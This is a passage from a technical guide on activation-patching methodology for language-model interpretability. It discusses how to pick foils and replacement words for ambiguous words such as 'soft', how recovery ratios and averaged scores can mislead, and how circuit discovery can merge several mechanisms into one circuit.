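| | late | 0.17 | 0.96–0.97 | 820–1,033 |
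| Llama-3.2-3B | early | 0.48 | 0.28–0.34 | 0.05–0.11 |
| | middle | 0.55 | 0.73–0.78 | 14–24 |
| | late | 0.48 | 0.95–0.96 | 621–677 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | early | 0.38 | 0.23–0.24 | not given |
| | middle | 0.63 | 0.66–0.69 | not given |
| | late | 0.42 | 0.95 | 965–1,298 |

The meaning of these scores depends on the position of the patch, which the methods section calls "the target position". Its example prompts are "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The prompts are identical through "bank", so a patch at "bank" would replace a vector with an exact copy. A patch at the end of the sentence would replace the vector at "money" or "fishing", and neither word is ambiguous.

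The published list of patching prompts doesn't contain this example. Its sentences for "bank" are "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The words before "bank" differ, so a patch at "bank" can have an effect.

The scores show that the researchers must have taken the predictions at the position they patched. Late patches changed the predictions almost completely. After the last layer, there is no attention left to carry a change to another position, so a patch there can affect only the prediction at its own position. If that position is the target word, the experiment measures which word the model expects straight after "bank", and the rest of the sentence has no effect.

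This design then produces strong effects at late layers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls the residual stream at the last token "a full bottleneck" for the computation at that position. Replacing it after the final layer replaces everything that determines the prediction, so swap effectiveness is infinite for any two prompts, ambiguous or not. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes such late patches as equivalent to hard-coding the other prompt's output. In Pythia-2.8b on a question-answering task, patching before layer 13 changed nothing, and patching after layer 27 gave the other prompt's answer with over 80% probability.

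Patching one position in an early layer can have little effect because later layers can still get the same information from other positions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that forbid a word, found that patching one position in layers 0 to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. Similarly, a model that receives an early "bank" vector from the river sentence can pick up "local" again from the word before it.

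In the middle of the table, the match with the source rises from about a third or less to between two thirds and four fifths. By then, much of what distinguishes the two contexts has reached the ambiguous word. Some of this may be grammar rather than sense, because many of the pairs also switch between noun and verb. One pair kept for all three models was "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards", where the grammar alone calls for different next words after "her arm" and "to arm". Running the same test on "her walk" and "to walk", which share a core meaning, would show how much of the effect is grammar.

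### Copying from a word too early

In an antonym prompt, the answer comes several words after the cue, or at least after the ambiguous word. The model therefore has to settle the sense at "soft" early enough for attention at a later position to copy it. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposed that models sometimes fail because these steps happen in the wrong order. It called this a "race condition", the programming term for an error that occurs when one of two parallel processes finishes too late for the other.

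In one test, Gemma-2-9b-it received a cue such as "I am holding a fishing rod", then "I see a bank", then a yes-or-no question. Each item had two questions, "Is it a geographical feature?" and "Is it a financial institution?", and counted as correct only if the model answered both correctly. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%. Adding unrelated sentences around the cue sharply reduced accuracy.

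In several tests, the model's answer depended on the cue only in roughly the first half of its 42 layers. Blocking attention to the cue in those layers lowered accuracy, but blocking it in later layers had no effect. The logit lens at the end of the question began to distinguish right from wrong answers around layer 20. A sense that becomes clear at "bank" only after the first half of the layers comes too late to affect the answer.

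Patching supported the same account. When Lepori and colleagues took the vector at "bank" from a prompt without distractors and inserted it into the harder prompt, accuracy rose. It also rose when they moved a vector from a late layer back to an early layer at the same word, which suggests that the model resolved the sense, but too late. They counted a success if any of the layers they tried corrected both answers, so some successes could have been luck. Random noise is a reasonable check on this, and it helped far less, even with about 200 attempts per item compared with about ten for the vector from the easy prompt.

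The failure rates come from a 2024 model, and newer models may make fewer such errors. But the ordering constraint comes from the architecture. While a model computes one next word, a late layer at "bank" can't pass information to an early layer at the question.

This limits what late-layer vectors can show about antonyms. In "For a voice, the opposite of soft is", the late-layer vector at "soft" serves mainly to predict the next word. Even if it separates the senses of "soft" perfectly, that separation may not contribute to the answer the model gives at "is".

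### Setting up an antonym experiment

In an antonym study, the cue should therefore come before the word, as in "For a pillow, the opposite of soft is", or the prompt should repeat the word after the cue. The cues for both senses need the same number of tokens so that every later position lines up. This leaves fewer usable items. Scott and colleagues had 156 to 167 usable homonym pairs per model for measuring distances, but only 66 to 86 for patching.

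Using two cues for each sense, as RAW-C does, provides a control. Patching from "pillow" to "blanket" changes the cue but not the sense, so any effect on the preference for "hard" over "loud" is a baseline for comparing "pillow" with "voice". Adding a few words between the cue and the target, as Rivière and Trott did, shows whether a head attends to the cue or only to the previous word.

The patches should cover the cue, the ambiguous word, the positions between them and the final position, at every layer, because in other tasks the position where patching changes the answer depends on the layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that this position shifts from the subject word in early layers to the final token in late ones. *For What Reason?* (2026) reports a similar shift for the words "so" and "yet", which signal whether a cause or a contrast follows.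 Patching at those words changed the answer in early to middle layers, and patching at the final token did so in later middle layers.

Patching the whole residual stream shows by which layer the sense has reached a position, but not which component moved it there. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), such patches on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct showed a switch taking effect after layer 16. They could not show which attention components in layers 13 to 16 moved the information in. Finding the heads requires patching their outputs separately.

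A zero at "soft" also has more than one explanation, even when the cue comes first. The sense may reach "is" through the vector at "soft", or attention may copy it directly from "pillow". Blocking attention to "pillow" from every position except "soft" would distinguish these routes. If the answer still changes with the cue, the sense travels through "soft".

None of this is worth doing until the output shows that the cue works. One measure is the change in preference between the two opposites:

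cue effect = log(p(hard)/p(loud)) with "pillow" − log(p(hard)/p(loud)) with "voice"

A positive cue effect shows that the cue matters, but not that the model resolved both senses. If the model favours "hard" by 8 to 1 for a pillow and by 1.5 to 1 for a voice, the cue effect is log(8/1.5), or about 1.7, yet the model still prefers "hard" in both cases. The more common sense will nearly always pass, because the model would have chosen it anyway, so the test has to include the rarer one. As in the paired questions of Lepori and colleagues, a word should pass only if the model prefers "hard" to "loud" for the pillow and "loud" to "hard" for the voice. It is best to measure this on the exact prompt that will be patched, since a separate question about the meaning of "soft" may depend on different heads. The study should also report how many words fail, because the words that pass will be those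 whose rarer sense the model handles well.

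## Choosing the wrong answer and the replacement word in a patching test

Once a cue such as "pillow" has made the intended sense of "soft" clear, the researcher still has to choose a foil, which is the wrong answer whose logit is subtracted, and a word to replace "soft" in the counterfactual prompt. Both choices are harder than usual for a word with several opposites, because the obvious foil may be a right answer in another sense, and the replacement word may also have several opposites.

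### Three invented components

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose three components of a model affect its answers to antonym prompts about "soft". Half the prompts concern texture and half concern sound.

- O adds 2 to the logits of both "hard" and "loud" on every prompt.
- T adds 1 to "hard" on texture prompts and 0.2 on sound prompts.
- S adds 1 to "loud" on sound prompts and 0.2 on texture prompts.

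None of them affects "green". Suppose also that patching a component into the counterfactual run adds exactly these amounts, so each score is a simple subtraction.

| Component | Texture prompts, "hard" − "loud" | Texture prompts, "hard" − "green" | All prompts, "hard" − "loud" | All prompts, right opposite − other opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| S | −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

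On texture prompts with "loud" as the foil, O scores 2 − 2 = 0 and doesn't show up in the results. With "green" as the foil, O scores 2, twice as much as T, and looks like the main part of the circuit.

Zhang and Nanda would count the zero as an advantage. They imagine a head that raises the logit of every name on the indirect-object task, and argue that it doesn't belong in that circuit even though it matters to the output. They recommend the logit difference partly because it excludes such heads. For "soft", the logit difference also excludes the component that does most to make the model produce an opposite. That is fine in a study of how the model chooses between senses, but a diagram titled "the antonym circuit" should include that component.

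"Green" has the reverse problem of excluding too little. O would still score 2 if it raised every word associated with "soft", including "gentle". Using "gentle" as the foil would show whether O favours opposites over near-synonyms, and using "slow" would show whether it favours the opposites of "soft" over those of other words.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found the same dependence when they traced a prediction back to the words of the prompt. GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods usually give most of the credit to the last word before the answer, which explains little beyond the "-ing". When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the credit went to "dog", but when they asked why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking", the credit went to "stop".

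They make a small change to the standard method, taking the gradient of the target's score minus the foil's instead of the target's score alone. To test it, they used sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammatical form. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" determines "themselves", and the foil is "herself". Across 12 kinds of grammatical contrast and two models, explanations with a foil generally matched the known evidence better than those without one, which didn't always beat random scores. But each of these sentences came with a wrong answer that differed from the right one in exactly one respect, and "soft" has no such ready-made foil.

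### Letting the model pick the foil

A large study needs a rule for choosing foils. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses model failures, starts from the token the model wrongly produced and contrasts it with the highest-ranked of the model's ten most likely tokens that would lead to a better continuation. If none is suitable, it repeats the search with a stronger model from the same family, and if that also fails, it uses human judgement. If a model answered "hard" for a voice, this rule would probably select "loud". That is a good choice for finding out why the model missed the sense, but it gives O a score of zero.

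*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts models, uses a simpler rule, choosing as the foil the highest-scoring token other than the reference answer from a saved set of candidates. On a list of antonyms, this rule could change what is measured from word to word. When the answer is "hard", the foil may be "loud", another opposite of "soft", but when the answer is "slow", the foil may be "quick", a synonym of "fast". A component like O would then score 0 on words with two strong opposites and 2 on the rest. If a fifth of the words had two strong opposites, its average would be 1.6, a score it gets on none of the words.

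The same paper fixes both tokens before any intervention, and antonym studies should too. Suppose the logits are 5 for "hard", 4 for "loud" and 3 for "slow", and a patch lowers "loud" by 2. If "loud" is fixed as the foil, the margin between "hard" and the foil rises from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. If the foil is whichever rival has the highest logit at the time, it changes to "slow" after the patch, so the margin rises only to 2 and the gain appears to be 1.

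### When a right answer counts as wrong

Now suppose the dataset pairs "soft" only with "hard" and counts "hard" as right on every prompt, including those about sound. With "loud" as the foil, the averages over both kinds of prompt are

T: (1 + 0.2) / 2 = +0.6

S: (−0.2 − 1) / 2 = −0.6

S helps the model find the right opposite on half the prompts, yet it looks like a suppressor, a component that works against the right answer. The mistake would be easy to believe because real suppressors exist, such as two well-known heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's score on the indirect-object task. If each prompt is scored by its own right answer, T and S both average +0.4 (last column of the table).

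A negative logit difference can mean that a component lowers "hard" or that it raises "loud", so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of both answers. S raises "loud" by 0.6 on average and leaves "hard" unchanged, whereas a true suppressor of "hard" with the same score might lower "hard" by 0.6 and leave "loud" unchanged. They also warn that a patch that only damages the model can produce a false positive. The counterfactual run usually gives the foil a high probability, so the damage can lower that probability and improve the score.

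Scoring by the probability of "hard" wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, since raising "loud" takes probability away from "hard". Probability can also miss real suppressors. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, the counterfactual run gave the right name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two known suppressor heads scored −0.022 and went undetected because the cutoff, two standard deviations from the mean, was −0.027. Scoring by logit difference detected both.

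### Positive and negative scores that cancel

Wrong labels can also remove a component from the results. Suppose T and S are neurons in the same MLP layer, and the researcher patches the whole layer. Its score for "hard" minus "loud" is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 on texture prompts and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 on sound prompts. The average is zero, although the layer favours the right opposite on every prompt.

Averaging the signed estimates from attribution patching also gives zero, because the model in this example responds linearly, so the estimates equal the true effects. Exact patching doesn't help, because the averaging causes the error.

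To avoid such losses, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the effects. They also define a cancellation ratio for each component:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |Σ effect| / Σ |effect|

The sums run over pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts. The ratio is 0 when all effects have the same sign, and 1 when positive and negative effects cancel completely. Kramár and colleagues report that effects often cancel across prompts on the indirect-object task, though they didn't measure how many important components this would hide.

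In the invented example, the layer has a ratio of 1, which would alert the researcher. But S has a ratio of 0, because the bad labels make it look harmful on both kinds of prompt. A low cancellation ratio therefore doesn't show that the labels are right.

Absolute values, however, hide the direction of an effect. T and S both score 0.6, although one raises "hard" and the other raises "loud". Noise also never averages out, so a component with random effects of +0.1 and −0.1 scores 0.1 however many prompts the study has. It is safer to report both the signed and absolute averages.

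Automatic circuit methods often add up scores over token positions as well, so positive and negative scores can cancel there too. With the prompt "For a pillow, the opposite of soft is", a component might favour "hard" at "pillow" and "loud" at "soft". To test how much this matters, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task twice, once using absolute scores throughout and once letting scores cancel across positions within each prompt. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data.

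*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured the total attribution lost to cancellation across positions on a different task, whose prompts contain a repeated passage. In five models, the loss was 7% to 13% of the absolute attribution. Haklay and colleagues reported a larger figure, but they measured changes in rank near the top of the list. The two results are compatible because a modest overall loss can still reorder the few connections that a researcher keeps.

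### Unstable signs

A connection's score can also change sign from one sample of prompts to another. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored connections on ten samples of the same task. Scores were positive in some samples and negative in others for 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, and for 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

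They treated unstable signs as possibly caused by noise and filtered them out by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets at random from the original, with replacement, and scoring every connection on each. They kept a connection only if the confidence interval of its average score lay clearly on one side of zero.

The filter had mixed effects on the indirect-object task. For GPT-2, it raised the benchmark's performance measure on the validation data from 2.93 to 3.19, but it also raised the distance from the full model, where lower is better, from 0.041 to 0.097. For Gemma-2, both measures improved.

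On a mixed set of antonym prompts, this filter could remove the components that select the sense. The MLP layer in the invented example has an average score near zero, and its sign in any sample depends on whether texture or sound prompts are in the majority. The filter could therefore remove it as noise, although its effect on each kind of prompt is large and consistent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the filter may suppress components with "strong but inconsistent impacts" on the model's behaviour. Scoring each sense separately before filtering would keep the layer and reduce the risk of a merged circuit, which mixed datasets can produce.

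### Recovery ratios when the opposites are close

The usual recovery ratio divides a patch's effect by the gap between the clean and counterfactual margins, which can be very small if the two opposites compete closely. Suppose a patch always adds 0.5 to the margin of "hard" over "loud":

| Prompt | Clean margin | Counterfactual margin | Gap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear sense | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
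| Clear texture cue | 4.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 / 4.0 = 0.125 |

The patch has the same effect in both cases, but the first result looks like far more than full recovery and the second like a minor contribution. If "loud" is slightly ahead in the clean run, at a margin of −0.1, the gap is −0.2 and the recovery is −2.5, so a patch that raises "hard" would appear to work against it.

The result also depends on the order of averaging. The mean of the two recoveries in the table is 1.31, while dividing the average effect by the average gap gives 0.5 / 2.1 = 0.24. The second figure is more stable, but it mostly reflects the prompt with the clear cue, which supplies 95% of the total gap.

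Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same problem in real data. They re-examined a published circuit for the indirect-object task, whose discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. That figure came from dividing one average by another. When they instead averaged the percentages for each prompt, the result was substantially higher, and a few prompts had recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent. Their ratio has no counterfactual baseline, but it too becomes unstable when the model barely favours the right name.

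Miller and colleagues take the wide spread to mean that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They may be right, but with words like "soft", small gaps alone would produce some of the spread.

Discarding prompts with small gaps stabilises the ratio, but those are often the prompts where the two opposites compete. The alternative is to report the effect in logits, which is 0.5 in both rows, along with the two margins.

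### The replacement word has opposites too

In the benchmark that Arad and colleagues used, the foil is the right answer to the counterfactual prompt, so the replacement word determines the foil. Replacing "soft" with "fast" makes the foil "slow", but replacing it with "quiet" makes the foil "loud", which is also a valid opposite of "soft".

The replacement also determines which components a patching test can find. On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda usually found only one of the three copying heads when they changed the second mention of the repeated name. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three in almost all their tests.

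For example, suppose O adds 2 to every opposite of the word in the prompt. Patching its activation from the "soft" prompt into the counterfactual run adds 2 to "hard" and "loud", and removes the 2 that O had added to each opposite of the replacement word.

| Replacement for "soft" | Its opposites | Net change in logits | "hard" − "loud" | "hard" − counterfactual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hard", a partner | "soft", "easy" | "hard" +2, "loud" +2, "soft" −2, "easy" −2 | 0 | 4 |
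| "quiet", a synonym for sound | "loud" | "hard" +2 | 2 | 2 |
| "fast", an unrelated word | "slow" | "hard" +2, "loud" +2, "slow" −2 | 0 | 4 |

With "quiet" as the replacement, O scores 2 even though the foil is "loud". O adds the same amount to "loud" in both runs, so that contribution cancels and the score reflects only its effect on "hard". This makes O look like a component for texture, although it raises both opposites of "soft" equally. Repeating the test with "fast" as the replacement would reveal the mistake, because the score for "hard" minus "loud" would drop to zero.

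Using a partner as the replacement word has a different drawback. Changing "soft" to "hard" introduces "easy", which is another opposite of "hard" but is unrelated to "soft". Suppose another component, D, deals with difficulty and adds 1 to "easy" when the prompt contains "hard". Patching in D's activation from the "soft" prompt removes that 1. D therefore scores +1 and enters the circuit for "soft" if the foil is "easy", but scores zero if the foil is "soft".

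Replacing a word with its opposite also puts the expected answer into the counterfactual prompt. If a head lowers the score of any word already in the prompt, it lowers "soft" in the clean run and "hard" in the counterfactual run. Patching it therefore improves the score for "hard" minus "soft". The head would then look like part of the antonym mechanism even though it does nothing specific to opposites.

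Replacing a word with a synonym for one of its senses keeps that sense fixed, so the test can look for what the other sense adds. For example, replacing "soft" with "quiet" keeps the sound sense and removes the texture sense. An unrelated word such as "fast" changes both senses at once, so the test finds components that carry the word's identity but can't separate texture from sound. An unrelated word also needs to be checked for several opposites of its own, since a "fast" knot is firmly tied, and the opposite is then "loose" rather than "slow".

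Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring and a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit. For "soft", a study could start by swapping only the cue, then use "quiet" as the replacement word, and finish with several unrelated words. A component that appears with only one replacement needs a narrower label than one that appears with all of them.

### Keeping both scored answers fixed

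The experiment closest to this problem fixes both scored answers and changes only the word that causes the conflict. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapted it from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In one item, the prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The target is "forest", and the distractor is "hospital", which goes with the usual meaning. A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a neutral word such as "class" in both places. The score is

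S = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

and interference is the average score on the control prompts minus the score on the conflict prompt. Because "forest" and "hospital" are the same in both, the difference can't come from one answer being a more common word than the other.

For this item, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct scored 16.64 on average with six neutral words and 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.61. Even with "doctor", the model still strongly favoured "forest" over "hospital", so a test that counted only right and wrong answers would have missed the effect.

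Wang tested 176 items on 11 open-weight models with four prompt styles. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71.

| Kind of redefinition | Items | Example (distractor) | Mean interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 80 | "small" means "big" ("tiny") | 1.16 |
| Polysemy or named entity | 30 | "bass" means "music" ("fish") | 2.66 |
| Technical term | 30 | "thread" means "process" ("sewing") | 2.54 |
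| Arbitrary | 36 | "apple" means "river" ("fruit") | 3.97 |

The scores are natural logarithms, so an average of 1.16 means the usual meaning typically reduced the odds of the target over the distractor by a factor of about 3, and an average of 2.66 means a factor of about 14.

The gap between these two groups doesn't show that antonyms cause less trouble. The antonym prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the others asked for "a word related to" it, and Wang notes that this could affect the comparison. The antonym items also don't set two opposites against each other. When a prompt defines "small" as "big", the distractor is "tiny", a synonym of "small" in its ordinary sense. The polysemy items are closer to the problem of "soft", since "music" and "fish" both belong to established senses of "bass".

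Wang also measured each model's ordinary preference for the distractor, using a prompt with no redefinition. Each extra unit of preference predicted 0.15 more interference in the polysemy group and 0.03 more in the antonym group, where the effect was not distinguishable from zero. A model's probabilities on a neutral prompt are therefore useful for screening words, but they may not predict how much one opposite will interfere with another.

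### What the patches restored

Wang then used patching on the antonym items to find which activations could remove the interference. In five models with one to two billion parameters, Wang copied residual-stream vectors from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions: the defined word, the target word in the definition, and the defined word's later appearance in the question.

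Patching all three positions restored between 0.92 and 1.06 of the lost margin, depending on the model. The best two-position patch at the same layer restored 0.59 to 0.89. In all five models, this pair was the defined word and its later appearance, the two places where the prompts contain different words. Patching them in an early layer is close to rewriting the prompt, so high recovery there is weak evidence about the mechanism.

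The target word is more informative because it is the same in both prompts, so in "small means big" the vector at "big" can differ only because of the context before it. To test whether that vector mattered, Wang left the other two patches unchanged and took the vector at the target position from another item, the donor. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model. The separate logits, given below as changes from the unpatched conflict prompt, show why.

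| Model | Same item: target | Same item: distractor | Same item: recovery | Donor: target | Donor: distractor | Donor: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.39 | −3.13 | 0.99 | −12.79 | −5.34 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-IT | −6.97 | −11.05 | 0.92 | −16.48 | −13.70 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.17 | −3.72 | 1.05 | −8.04 | −6.02 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | −1.78 | −5.60 | 1.04 | −16.92 | −8.03 | −2.43 |
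| OLMo-1B | −1.38 | −3.41 | 1.06 | −7.68 | −5.50 | −1.14 |

The distractor's logit falls in every row, whether or not the patch works. It falls further with the donor patch, even though that patch makes the margin worse. A researcher who recorded only the distractor's logit would conclude that the donor patch suppressed the old meaning better. The successful patch differs mainly in preserving more of the target's logit.

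These results also show how recovery ratios can mislead. The donor patch had its most negative recovery in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at −4.26, but it lowered the logit margin more in Gemma-2-2B-IT (by 8.89) than in Qwen (by 7.45). Qwen had a smaller gap to restore, which inflates its ratio. Wang also reports that, for every item, the same-item patch left the margin at least 1.9 higher than the donor patch did, a result that doesn't depend on the gap.

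The donor control can mislead because the donor item usually has a different target word, so the swap might replace the vector at "big" with one from "cold". The logit of "big" could then fall because the patch removed the word "big", even if its link to "small" didn't matter. Wang suggests using donors with the same target. For example, a prompt that defines "little" as "big" could supply the vector for "small means big". If recovery still fell, the vector would have to carry something specific to the defined word.

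The choice of items also limits the result. Wang patched only antonym items that had single-token words, used one style of prompt, and showed interference in the model. Requiring interference ensures a positive gap, but it excludes words for which the two meanings don't conflict. Gemma-2-2B-IT had only 14 usable items, while the other models each had 32. Wang didn't patch the polysemy items, so nobody yet knows whether patching the same three positions would restore the intended sense of "bass".

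### Reporting the results

A table of logit changes for each answer makes most of these errors visible, and it costs little. After a patched run, the researcher can read off the logits of "hard", "loud", "gentle", "slow" and "green" together, then calculate the score for any foil by subtraction. Attribution patching needs one backward pass per answer, so five answers take five passes. The following rules would suit a study of words with several opposites:

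1. Choose the answers before patching. Include every known opposite of the word, a near-synonym, an opposite of some other word, and an unrelated word.
2. Report the change in each answer's logit, as well as the difference. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect a model's output, so subtract the average over the vocabulary first.
3. Mark the right answer separately for each prompt, according to its sense. Give the results for each sense before any overall average, and give that average in both signed and absolute form.
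4. Report each patch's effect in logits, with the clean and counterfactual margins beside it. If a recovery ratio is also useful, state whether it is an average of ratios or a ratio of averages.
5. Repeat the main tests with at least two replacement words that have different opposites. If a control uses a donor, choose one with the same target word where possible.
6. Put the comparison into the component's label. "Raises 'hard' over 'loud' on texture prompts" describes T accurately, whereas "antonym head" doesn't.

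## Finding out whether one circuit mixes several mechanisms

Once the foils and replacement words are chosen, each prompt gives a set of patching scores. Combining these scores across prompts that use different senses of "soft" can produce a merged circuit.

### One average, one circuit

The standard automatic methods score every edge (a connection between two components) on each prompt. They average each edge's scores over the dataset, rank the edges, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a chosen faithfulness, generally at least 0.8. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that no step checks whether the model processes all the prompts the same way. If it doesn't, the procedure still returns a single circuit.

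Three edges with invented scores show what can go wrong.

| Edge | Texture prompts | Sound prompts | Average, equal numbers | Average, nine texture prompts to one sound prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the circuit is limited to two edges, the balanced dataset gives A and B. No prompt uses both of them, and the circuit leaves out C, the only edge that every prompt uses. The unbalanced dataset gives A and C and drops B, the edge for sound. Natural text is often this unbalanced. With Justeson and Katz's counts for "short", an edge that matters only for "tall" would keep about a tenth of its score. Scores of opposite sign can also cancel, even in balanced data.

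### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues deliberately produced a merged circuit by mixing arithmetic prompts, such as "10 + 50 =", with entity-binding prompts, which list what each box contains and require the model to name the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found one circuit from 600 arithmetic prompts, one from 600 binding prompts, and one from 300 of each. They kept the top 5% of edges for each circuit and tested it on 200 new prompts per task.

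| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, and a score of −0.17 is worse than the result of replacing every component with its counterfactual activation. The mixed circuit works on both tasks. It scores 0.70 against the binding circuit's 0.60, but this difference may mean little, because resampling the test prompts can shift a binding score in this model by about 0.1.

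Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the binding one, and 2% in neither. This suggests that averaging combined two mechanisms rather than uncovering a third that serves both tasks. The uneven split also shows that equal numbers of prompts don't guarantee equal shares of edges.

Those results come from EAP-IG, a refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Rai and colleagues used it on ten combinations of model and task pair. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. When single-task circuits were tested on the other task, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. The two tasks didn't need equal shares of the data. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed indirect-object prompts with prompts that continue a repeated list. When indirect-object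 prompts made up 30% of the data, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the score of a dedicated indirect-object circuit, and at 40% it matched the dedicated circuit's score.

With ordinary attribution patching, the pattern held in seven of nine combinations. One of the two exceptions was arithmetic and binding in Llama, the pair in the table above. The mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on binding, even though 73% of its edges also belonged to the binding circuit. A circuit can therefore contain most of a mechanism's edges without reproducing its behaviour, so counting edges cannot replace testing behaviour. Rai and colleagues describe merging as a possibility, "not an outcome that occurs in every mixture".

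### Why a faithful circuit can still be a merged one

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. When researchers test the mixed circuit on an arithmetic prompt, its binding edges carry their normal activations. Those edges hardly affect the sum, so including them hardly changes the faithfulness score. Even the full model, which contains every mechanism, has a faithfulness of exactly 1. Only the limit on circuit size discourages unneeded edges, and a 5% limit evidently left room for large parts of both mechanisms.

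Reporting faithfulness separately for each sense is still worthwhile because it would reveal a circuit that fails on one sense. It wouldn't reveal a merged circuit, which would pass on both. Suppose nine in ten test prompts concern texture and the rest concern sound. A circuit that scores 1 on texture and 0 on sound averages 0.9, which hides its complete failure on sound. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found failures of this kind in two published circuits, whose worst results were far from their averages. The indirect-object circuit, for instance, tended to fail in romantic contexts.

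In the arithmetic experiment, the low scores of each task's circuit on the other task (−0.17 and 0.12) revealed the merger. To get such scores for "soft", a researcher has to find a circuit on each sense alone and then test it on the other sense.

### Variants of a single task

Arithmetic and entity binding are very different tasks, so it is no surprise that a model handles them differently. The two senses of "soft" are more like two variants of one task. Rai and colleagues studied that case too, with 32 variants of four tasks. They compared variants that differ in one respect, such as the number of items, the word order, or the use of letters in place of names. For circuits C and test prompts D, they defined

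shortfall from i to j = faithfulness(C_j on D_j) − faithfulness(C_i on D_j)

The shortfall is how much worse a borrowed circuit does on a variant than the variant's own circuit. A transfer counts as failed only if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor, estimated by resampling the test prompts and rescoring the same circuit. The median floor was 0.056. The tests covered 136 pairs across three models.

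| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In the other three tasks combined, 15 of 35 pairs transferred in both directions.

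One-way transfer was the most common result, and it is hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight objects in the list, the first object's circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth object's own circuit. In the other direction, the eighth object's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first, compared with 0.80 for the first object's own circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that the mechanism for the eighth object may include everything needed for the first, or that the two mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap. For "soft", full inclusion would fit a model that treats texture as the default sense. The sound circuit might then contain the whole texture route plus some parts that override it.

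A weak circuit can also produce a one-way result. For lists of three objects, Qwen's circuit scored only 0.41 on its own prompts. The circuits for the other six list lengths all scored higher on those prompts, while the three-object circuit fell short by at least 0.26 on the prompts for each other length. All six pairs therefore count as one-way, and would even if the model handled every list length alike. The test also counts a score of 1.22 as a successful transfer, although the circuit then favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

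The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. In each of the three models, one of these pairs came from replacing people's names with labels such as "Person X". But a few of the failures were narrow. One shortfall was 0.059, just above the floor of 0.053, and the floor doesn't account for how much a circuit would change if researchers found it again from new prompts.

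That change can be large. Circuits from two halves of the same variant had a Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.58, while the seven failing pairs ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. But overlap doesn't predict the outcome in general, since the median was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

### Grouping the prompts first

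Researchers can compare variants only if they already suspect where the differences lie. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts automatically before averaging. Their version of this idea, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

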